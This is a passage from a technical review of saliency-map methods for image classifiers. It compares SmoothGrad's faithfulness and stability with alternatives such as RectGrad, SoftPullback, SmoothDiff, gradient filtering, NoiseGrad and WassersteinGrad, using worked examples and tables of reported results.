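The first term is the drop in score that the map predicts, which is the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by its value on the map. The bracketed term is the actual drop. For the three-pixel linear classifier from earlier, changing the third pixel from 0.8 to black gives a predicted drop of 2 × 0.8, or 1.6, which equals the actual drop. The two drops are always equal for the gradient of a linear model, so its infidelity is always zero.

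For other models, the result depends on the size of the change. The rippled function, f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(300x), has a plain gradient of 4 at x = 0 and a SmoothGrad value of 1.03 with σ = 0.01. The next table shows the predicted effect of brightening the pixel, based on each value.

| Increase in brightness | Actual rise in score | Plain gradient's prediction | SmoothGrad's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
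| 1 of 255 steps | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| 10 of 255 steps | 0.032 | 0.157 | 0.040 |
| 10 percent of the range | 0.090 | 0.400 | 0.103 |

The plain gradient is more accurate for a single brightness step, while SmoothGrad is much more accurate for larger changes. Which map is more faithful depends on the changes used to measure infidelity, so a claim about infidelity means little without a description of them.

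Yeh and colleagues also define max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the map when the image changes by no more than a given amount. When it is low, two nearly identical photographs of a dog get similar maps. But a map that gives every pixel of every photograph the same value has zero max-sensitivity, and it shows nothing about what the model relies on. A network may also respond abruptly to a small change in the image, in which case a faithful map should change too.

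Yeh and colleagues prove that a smoothed map's sensitivity is never greater than the average sensitivity of the original maps around the image. Their result for infidelity needs more assumptions. It says that the smoothed map's infidelity is at most

C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)

times the average infidelity of the maps of the noisy copies. C₁ is small if the change I affects the score by nearly the same amount in every noisy copy, compared with the size of the maps' errors. C₂ is small if those errors point in different directions and cancel. For example, if C₁ is 0.01 and C₂ is 0.5, the limit is 0.625, so smoothing removes at least 37.5 percent of the infidelity. The formula is useful only if C₁ is below 0.25, a stricter condition than the one Yeh and colleagues state, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

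This is a precise version of the idea that smoothing removes errors and not information. Smoothing does this when the network responds steadily to large changes in its input but its gradient fluctuates. The measurements show how often this happened in practice.

| Images and map | Max-sensitivity, plain | Max-sensitivity, SmoothGrad | Infidelity, plain | Infidelity, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
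| Digits, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| Digits, gradient × image | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient × image | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient × image | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Smoothing more than halved the infidelity of gradient maps for digits. It made the ImageNet maps about twice as stable but barely changed their infidelity. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomization tests, had an infidelity of 0.15 on ImageNet, lower than the gradient maps with or without smoothing. A map that Yeh and colleagues designed to minimize infidelity reached 0.04.

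Yeh and colleagues also tested whether lower infidelity helps people see what a network relies on. One network classified pictures of birds and frogs using the animal, and another used a caption beside it. Sixteen people looked at maps and judged which half of the picture the network was using. They were right 47 percent of the time with plain gradients, 50 percent with SmoothGrad and 88 percent with a map that minimized infidelity. Each figure is based on 32 answers, so SmoothGrad's lead over plain gradients is one answer. The map that minimized infidelity had an advantage because it was optimized for the effect of removing the left or right half of the picture, the same halves people had to choose between.

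### Tests with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by controlling what a network can learn. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned new labels at random, so that the birds no longer helped predict the label. They then altered the photographs that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark, darkening the center or blurring the edges. A network could do better than chance on new photographs only by detecting the alteration.

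They trained 100 networks this way, and 70 percent of them were more than 95 percent accurate. For these networks, almost all the importance on a map should fall in the area where the alteration could appear. That area matters even in unaltered photographs, because a network can use the absence of a watermark as evidence.

The test included SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies and a noise level of 15 percent, along with plain gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. None of the five consistently put nearly all of the importance in the altered area. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69 percent of the importance in altered areas that covered 40 percent of the image. As a network became more accurate during training, it must have relied more on the alteration, but the share of importance in the altered area showed little or no consistent increase, except for SHAP with watermarks.

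A network with high accuracy must use the altered area, but it may not use all of it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a network that classified every training image correctly from objects near the edge, while ignoring equally informative objects in the center. A faithful map of that network would leave out the center and score lower on a test that expected both. To avoid this problem, they set the weights by hand. The test by Zhou, Booth and colleagues mostly avoids it because it only requires a map to put little importance outside the altered area.

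### Information or visual prominence?

A map may correctly highlight a watermark for the wrong reason. Clark and colleagues trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, so it helped predict the answer. In another, it appeared on half of each and was uninformative. The third had no watermarks. The researchers then computed maps for test photographs with and without the watermark and compared the average importance in the watermark's area with the average over the whole image.

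In every version, the area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. Whether a watermark was present explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation, depending on the attribution method, while whether it had been informative during training explained at most 3 percent. But the networks had learned different things. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, those trained with informative watermarks scored 0.92 on similar photographs but 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the answer.

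Clark and colleagues conclude that visual prominence drives these maps. They tested Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, but not SmoothGrad or plain saliency. Some of the effect comes from operations that plain gradients don't involve. When the researchers reversed the color scale so that bright pixels had low values, but kept the pictures otherwise identical, Gradient SHAP and one version of relevance propagation gave watermarks less importance instead of more. Those two methods therefore depend heavily on the pixel values themselves. Deconvolution still highlighted the watermark, which suggests that it responds to edges and other visible structure.

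A feature can also influence a network without being informative. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on ordinary photographs and 0.87 when half of the photographs had a watermark. The watermark evidently changed some of their answers, so a map that highlighted it would not be entirely wrong. A network trained with uninformative watermarks may need to detect them to discount them. The study therefore provides evidence that people can't use these maps to find out what was informative in the training data, but weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful. To find out how SmoothGrad behaves, researchers could repeat the experiment with plain, signed and absolute versions.

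### The network or its average over noise

SmoothGrad gives the gradient of the smoothed score, not of the score the network uses. This is a serious objection if the network relies on something the noise destroys. Zhou, Booth and colleagues note that SmoothGrad's maps are easier to read, but that it isn't clear whether saliency maps should be smooth.

Smoothing can hide a feature that a model relies on, as a network built by hand by Zhang and colleagues illustrates. The network counts pixels of certain exact colors, such as red 255, green 127 and blue 0, and a pixel doesn't count if any of the three values is off by a full step. Their main comparison doesn't include SmoothGrad, but we can calculate what noise would do. At a noise level of 10 percent, the chance that all three values stay within one step of their target is about 3 in 100,000. Hardly any pixels would count in the noisy copies,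 so the smoothed score would contain almost no trace of the pixel count the network was built to measure.

Few trained networks are that brittle, but the blurred edges in the bird experiment pose a similar problem. A network can detect blur from the lack of fine detail, and random noise adds fine detail everywhere. The noise may therefore hide the difference the network learned to use, in which case a smoothed map would show how the network behaves without that clue.

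Defenders of smoothing can reply that a network's decision rarely depends on one exact set of pixel values. A second photograph of a dog, taken a moment after the first, would differ slightly in nearly every pixel value, but the network should still classify it as a dog. An explanation that changes completely between the two photographs doesn't identify a stable reason for the classification. Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to its assumptions, which include what neighborhood counts as local. Plain saliency uses an infinitely small neighborhood, and SmoothGrad uses one whose size depends on σ.

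This reply justifies averaging over nearly identical photographs, but not necessarily over copies with 15 percent noise, which changes a typical pixel by dozens of brightness steps and makes the picture visibly grainy. At that level, we also need to check whether the network still makes the same decision, which is easy because noise tunneling already runs the network on every noisy copy. If the network still labels 48 of 50 copies "dog", the map describes how it behaves around that decision. If it labels only 20 that way, most of the gradients come from images that it labels as something else.

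The plain gradient is the right choice for studying how a network responds to tiny changes, as in research on adversarial examples, where smoothing would hide the weakness. The smoothed gradient is right for a system that averages its scores over the same noise, as classifiers with randomized smoothing do. Neither map is reliable alone for finding a hidden flaw, such as reliance on a watermark or a scanner artifact. Comparing maps at several noise levels can reveal clues that disappear as σ grows, and removing a suspected clue from the image tests its effect directly.

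For comparisons with human vision, the gradient averaged over a neighborhood of the image is usually better than the gradient at the image alone, because people can't see many of the changes that make the plain gradient fluctuate. But this argument applies only to signed averages, because Absolute SmoothGrad is not the gradient of the smoothed score.

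## Can other methods remove the noise better or more cheaply?

Several methods produce cleaner maps than plain saliency with much less computation than noise tunneling, and some beat SmoothGrad on tests of faithfulness or localization. But most of them don't estimate the same quantity as SmoothGrad. They start from different ideas about what the noise is, and they change the backward pass, the finished map, the random noise or the network itself.

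### RectGrad: blocking weak signals

Smilkov and colleagues attributed the speckle to a gradient that fluctuates with tiny changes to the image. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2019) proposes instead that it comes from irrelevant features. A ReLU unit passes on any positive signal, including signals from these features, so the gradient can be nonzero in parts of the image that hardly affect the answer.

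Their method, RectGrad, blocks these signals during the backward pass. At each ReLU unit, it multiplies the unit's activation by the gradient from the layers above and lets the gradient through only if the product exceeds a threshold. The next table shows what happens to three units when the threshold is 1.

| Unit | Activation | Arriving gradient | Product | Ordinary backpropagation | RectGrad |
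|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 6 | passes | passes |
| B | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | passes | blocks |
| C | 2 | −3 | −6 | passes | blocks |

At the end, RectGrad multiplies the result by the pixel values and discards anything negative. The whole procedure takes only one backward pass.

To support their explanation, Kim, Koo and colleagues covered the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with random pixels. This made the corner useless for classification, but the trained network's saliency maps still showed it as somewhat important, so they call such maps untruthful. However, a network can respond to a feature that carries no information, as Clark and colleagues found with watermarks. If changing the random corner changes the network's score, a nonzero gradient there is correct.

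A second experiment, on 100 images, supports the explanation better. Hiding the network's intermediate features on the object affected its decision more than hiding those in the background. Yet visual inspection of the features suggested that the network passed on both kinds about equally often.

Kim, Koo and colleagues compared RectGrad with SmoothGrad on ImageNet photographs, keeping only the top 5 percent of SmoothGrad's values to make the two methods' maps similarly sparse. Judged by eye, RectGrad's maps had almost no background noise. The maps depend heavily on the threshold, which is set as a percentile of the products in each layer. For a photograph of a butterfly, thresholds between the 80th and 90th percentiles highlighted the butterfly along with flowers or grass, while those above the 95th highlighted the spots on its wing. With a threshold of zero, RectGrad is the same as Guided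 Backpropagation multiplied by the image, and Guided Backpropagation had failed the randomization tests. Kim, Koo and colleagues argue that a high threshold avoids this problem, and report that RectGrad's maps changed when an adversarial example changed the network's answer.

### Semantic Pullbacks: softening the switches

Noise tunneling in effect turns each ReLU unit's on–off switch into a gradual one. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, get a similar effect from a formula. In the backward pass, their SoftPullback method multiplies the gradient at each unit by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the unit's input. If the formula is the cumulative normal distribution with their usual standard deviation of 0.6, a unit with an input of −0.3 passes 31 percent of the gradient instead of none, and a unit with an input of 0.3 passes 69 percent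 instead of all of it. The forward pass doesn't change, so the network's output stays the same. Computing one map takes about one backward pass.

The formula treats units as if they switched independently. Suppose a path runs through two units that are each on in half of the noisy copies. The path is open in a quarter of the copies if the units switch independently, but in half if they always switch together. Multiplying the two soft switches gives a quarter in both cases. SoftPullback therefore only approximates an average over nearby images. It also has no σ that a researcher could match to the noise in an experiment with people.

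Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives their results for ResNet50. "Focus" is the share of a map's importance that falls on pictures of the right category in a mosaic of several pictures. The two correlations measure how well importance predicts the effect of changing pixels.

| Method | Infidelity (lower is better) | Focus | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity correlation | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) |
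|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 83.3 | 0.634 | 0.241 | 0.275 | 0.952 |
| SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.640 | 0.331 | 0.364 | 0.639 |
| SoftPullback | 6.0 | 0.746 | 0.389 | 0.420 | 0.119 |
| SoftPullback averaged over noisy copies | 8.1 | 0.713 | 0.326 | 0.352 | 0.220 |

On every measure, SoftPullback beat SmoothGrad, which beat the plain gradient. The elevenfold drop in infidelity probably exaggerates the difference. Infidelity compares predicted changes in the score with actual ones, so a map with a poor pattern can improve just by having smaller values. SoftPullback gained between 0.06 and 0.11 over SmoothGrad on the correlations and the focus score, which don't depend on the map's scale.

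Adding noise to SoftPullback made all five scores worse, so for this network, sampling apparently has no benefit beyond what softening the switches already provides. SmoothGrad still had the best monotonicity correlation on the other two networks in the study. Satkiewicz and colleagues chose their default settings partly for how clear the pictures looked, which could make the maps look more like human visual cues without making them more faithful to the network.

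PullbackAscent belongs to a family of methods called Semantic Pullbacks. It changes the photograph in the direction of the soft pullback, recomputes the direction, and repeats this about five times. The map is the total change to the photograph. When the chosen category was "ostrich", necks, eyes and beaks appeared in photographs that contained no ostriches. Such a map can show the features the network associates with ostriches, but not which of the original pixels a person would need to recognize the object actually in the photograph.

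### Smoothed differentiation: the same average without sampling

*Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SmoothDiff, which has the same goal as SmoothGrad but replaces its sampling. SmoothDiff breaks the expected derivative of the network into expected derivatives of its parts. Only the nonlinear parts need special treatment, because the derivative of a linear layer is the same for every noisy copy.

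The reported speedup is more than a hundredfold. The baseline must be SmoothGrad with far more than the usual 50 copies, because 50 copies take only about 50 times as much computation as a single plain map. That comparison is reasonable for very precise maps, but someone who normally uses 50 copies can expect a smaller speedup, along with a more precise map than they had before.

Splitting an expected value into parts is exact only when the parts vary independently, so the two-unit example above applies here too. Anyone using SmoothDiff can check its accuracy on a few photographs by comparing its maps with SmoothGrad maps averaged over several thousand noisy copies.

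### Filtering the map

The simplest alternative is to compute one gradient map without added noise and then smooth it. If a row of the map has the values 3, −1, 3, −1, it is the sum of a constant 1 and a component that alternates between 2 and −2. A filter that removes high spatial frequencies, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next, leaves 1, 1, 1, 1.

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) introduces FORGrad, which filters gradients in this way, with a cutoff frequency chosen separately for each network architecture. (Sabine Muzellec also led the MAPS study.) Once the cutoff is known, a filtered map takes almost no more computation than a plain one. Filtering consistently improved gradient-based methods and made them competitive with slower methods that query the network many times. Where such a comparison relies on removing pixels, some of the improvement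 may come from blurriness itself, because Song and colleagues found that removal tests give blurrier maps higher scores.

It is harder to tell whether a filter removes an artifact or a real property of the network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues linked fine detail in the map to sharp transitions in the network's score. They describe smoothing as a trade-off, because a smoother function gives a simpler map but is further from the function the network computes.

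### Pooling the map, and the grid test

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, compared this kind of smoothing with SmoothGrad. They joined four photographs from different categories into a two-by-two grid, gave the grid to the network and computed a map for one of the categories. The score is the share of the map's positive importance that falls on that category's photograph, so a perfect map scores 1 and a map that spreads importance evenly scores 0.25.

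The test assumes that only the matching photograph supports each category. This can fail if, for example, two photographs show different breeds of dog, because the network may use features in one picture as evidence for the other breed. Rao and colleagues therefore added a version that cuts the connections between each category's score and the other three photographs. In this version, any importance outside the matching photograph is certainly an error, except where smoothing leaks across the border.

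They applied local smoothing, an ordinary Gaussian blur, to maps from Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient. For comparison, they applied SmoothGrad to the same two methods with 15 noisy copies, using whichever noise level between 1 and 30 percent worked best. On VGG11 and ResNet18, local smoothing scored better in three of the four combinations of method and network. The exception was Input × Gradient on ResNet18, where it didn't help. Local smoothing also took much less computation because it needs only one map.

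Pooling makes sense for Input × Gradient because, in a ReLU network, the Input × Gradient values of all the pixels add up to the score, apart from constant terms. In the first section's example, the three products, 0, −0.6 and 1.6, add up to the score of 1.0. Adding up the values in one neighborhood therefore estimates that neighborhood's contribution, which is easier to interpret than a single pixel's.

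Smoothing improves the grid score mainly by canceling positive values against negative ones. Suppose the right photograph has the values 4, −2, 4, −2 and a wrong one has 3, −3, 3, −3. The positive values add up to 8 and 6, so the score is 8/14, or 0.57. Averaging neighboring pixels turns the right photograph's values into 1, 1, 1, 1 and the wrong one's into zeros, which raises the score to 1. If we took absolute values first, both photographs would total 12, and the score would be 0.5 with or without smoothing. Blurring an absolute saliency map, such as one from Captum's default settings, should therefore barely change its grid score.

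The need for cancellation may also explain the failure on ResNet18. That network uses batch normalization, which centers the signals between layers around zero. Rao and colleagues argue that this scrambles the signs of pixels' contributions. Their extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), tested this by adding batch normalization to VGG19, which otherwise benefited from smoothing. With batch normalization added, more smoothing no longer gave any systematic improvement.

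These results provide little evidence about human alignment. Each photograph in the grid was 224 pixels wide, and the blur in the SmoothGrad comparison had a standard deviation of about 32 pixels. A blur that wide can keep the importance on the right photograph while erasing the difference in importance between a dog's eyes and its nose. Smoothing also made Integrated Gradients behave more like Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps. The rank correlation between the two methods' grid scores on VGG11 rose from 0.34 to 0.80. The comparison also didn't include SmoothGrad applied to plain saliency, the combination that did best in MAPS.

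### Adding noise to the weights

NoiseGrad adds random noise to the network's weights and averages the resulting maps. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the image. According to *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, it is unknown why NoiseGrad and SmoothGrad reduce the noise in a map. The smoothed-score identity partly explains why SmoothGrad does. The same reasoning applies to NoiseGrad, where the signed average over noisy weights is the gradient of the score averaged over slightly different networks.

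Woerl and colleagues found that separately trained networks have very different maps. Averaging maps over small changes to one network's weights doesn't solve this problem, because the changes produce similar networks that probably rely on the same features. Their average won't show what another training run would have favored.

Every altered network needs its own forward and backward pass, so NoiseGrad takes about as much computation as SmoothGrad for the same number of copies. FusionGrad takes more if it combines several sets of weights with several noisy images. For example, ten sets of weights with ten images each would take 100 gradients. In the ResNet50 tests by Satkiewicz and colleagues, FusionGrad had lower infidelity than SmoothGrad (58.5 against 66.9) but was less stable, with a max-sensitivity of 0.855 against 0.639. The other three scores differed by less than 0.02, so these results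 give little reason to prefer FusionGrad.

*AdaptGrad* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a more modest change. It still adds noise to the image, but adapts the sampling to reduce the speckle caused by pixel values outside the valid range.

### WassersteinGrad: averaging positions

SmoothGrad averages the maps from the noisy copies separately at each pixel. This works well if noise makes a feature on the map brighter or fainter, but less well if noise moves the feature. Suppose three noisy copies each produce a map with a single peak of height 3, the first at pixel 10, the second at 12 and the third at 14. Their average has three peaks of height 1, a pattern that appears in none of the three maps.

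In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) argue that we should expect such shifts. Many convolutional networks use max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in a small window. The backward pass sends the gradient only to that value's position, so the gradient moves if noise makes the value at another position the largest. In transformers, noise can change which parts of the input the attention mechanism combines.

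WassersteinGrad takes the absolute value of each noisy map, scales the map to add up to 1 and treats it as a pile of sand. It then looks for the pile that takes the least total work to reshape into each of the noisy maps, where the work grows with the square of the distance the sand moves. In the example, the result is a single peak at pixel 12. The computation takes 1.96 times as long as SmoothGrad.

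The team tested the method on a weather model for France to see how high-altitude wind affected the forecast of rain in Paris. At moderate noise levels, the forecast's error rose by less than 1 percent, but the center of the map moved an average of 10 to 15 kilometers, or about four to six grid points. In forecasts five hours ahead, it moved about 115 kilometers.

WassersteinGrad was much more stable than SmoothGrad. For one-hour forecasts, one measure of how much the map's pattern changes under small perturbations was about 21 times lower. Faithfulness improved far less. On a removal test for five-hour forecasts, WassersteinGrad scored 0.762 and SmoothGrad 0.757, with standard errors of about 0.016. The WassersteinGrad maps were also more spread out, and spread-out maps tend to change less when the input changes.

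Essafouri and colleagues did not test photographs, where averaging positions could go badly wrong. If half the noisy copies highlight a dog's left eye and the other half its right eye, SmoothGrad marks both eyes. WassersteinGrad would put the peak halfway between them, on the bridge of the nose.

### Training a different network

The methods so far explain an existing network. Training can instead produce a network whose plain saliency maps are clean, as Smilkov and colleagues found when they trained with noise. Bhusal and colleagues combined adversarial training with feature-map smoothing. Adversarial training repeatedly finds the small changes to the training images that most increase the network's error, and trains the network on the altered images. Feature-map smoothing applies a Gaussian blur to the features computed by an early layer and adds the result to the original features.

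| Network | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNette | Instability, CIFAR-10 | Instability, ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9% | 96.3% | 2.33 | 2.74 |
| Adversarial training | 80.5% | 70.8% | 2.55 | 2.88 |
| Adversarial training and smoothing | 80.8% | 66.6% | 2.54 | 2.77 |

"Instability" here measures how much a plain saliency map changes relative to the change in the network's output. Adversarial training increased instability, and smoothing partly reversed the increase, but the ordinary network still had the lowest values. Both techniques did make the maps of clean and noisy images more similar, which is another measure of stability. Whether adversarial training "stabilizes" saliency maps therefore depends on the measure used.

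Once trained, such a network needs only one backward pass per map, but training it takes a lot of computation. Each update took 20 additional gradient computations on ImageNette and 40 on CIFAR-10 to find the altered images.

A map of the smoothed network does not explain the ordinary network's answers. The accuracies on ImageNette imply that the ordinary network was right and the smoothed one wrong on at least 29.7 percent of the test photographs, and the smoothed network's map can't explain those correct answers. Even where both networks are right, they may rely on different features. Someone checking a medical classifier already in use therefore can't fix its noisy maps by training another classifier.

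Replacing the network is easier to justify in vision research, where the aim is to find a good model of human recognition rather than to explain one particular network. Researchers would still need to check that the new network's errors resemble people's, because a cleaner map from a network that behaves less like people would be worse for that purpose.

### Vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, including all the results from Rao and colleagues and from Bhusal and colleagues. Transformers may need different treatment, since Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues found that SmoothGrad barely changed the graininess of ViT-B16's maps.

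Satkiewicz and colleagues provide the most direct test of an alternative. They used the Pyramid Vision Transformer, which represents images in finer detail than a standard vision transformer. Attention has no hard switches to soften, so they instead treated the attention weights as fixed in the backward pass. An attention layer multiplies each piece of information, v, by a weight, a, and both depend on the image. The derivative of the product is av′ + a′v, where the primes mark derivatives with respect to a pixel. The pullback keeps only the first term. If a = 0.8, v = 3, v′ = 2 and a′ = −1, the true derivative is −1.4, while the pullback is 1.6.

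The pullback therefore leaves out a pixel's effect on the network's attention. Still, replacing gradients with pullbacks improved results in 13 of 20 comparisons on this transformer, worsened them in five and was inconclusive in two. On the two convolutional networks, it improved results in 33 of 40 comparisons.

Essafouri and colleagues' forecasting model also contains attention layers, but it combines them with convolutions, so we can't tell from its results how much the attention layers contributed to the shifting maps.

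### Which problem each group solves

| Approach | Problem it addresses | Cost of one map |
|---|---|---|
| RectGrad | The backward pass includes weak or opposing signals | One backward pass |
| SoftPullback | Units switch abruptly on and off | About one backward pass |
| SmoothDiff | SmoothGrad needs many copies to be precise | Over 100 times faster than precise sampling |
| Filtering or pooling | Single pixels' values are hard to interpret | One map and a filter |
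| NoiseGrad and FusionGrad | The map depends on the exact weights | One gradient per noisy copy |
| WassersteinGrad | Noise moves features around the map | About twice SmoothGrad's |
| Training a smoother network | The network's own gradient is erratic | One backward pass, after costly training |

None of the comparisons with SmoothGrad tested whether people could recognize an object from the pixels a map selects, so their scores can't be used to rank the methods by human alignment. For comparing a network with human classification images, SmoothDiff is the natural replacement for SmoothGrad because it is designed to estimate the same smoothed gradient. A pooled map is more useful as a control, since pooling smooths the map without averaging over noisy images.
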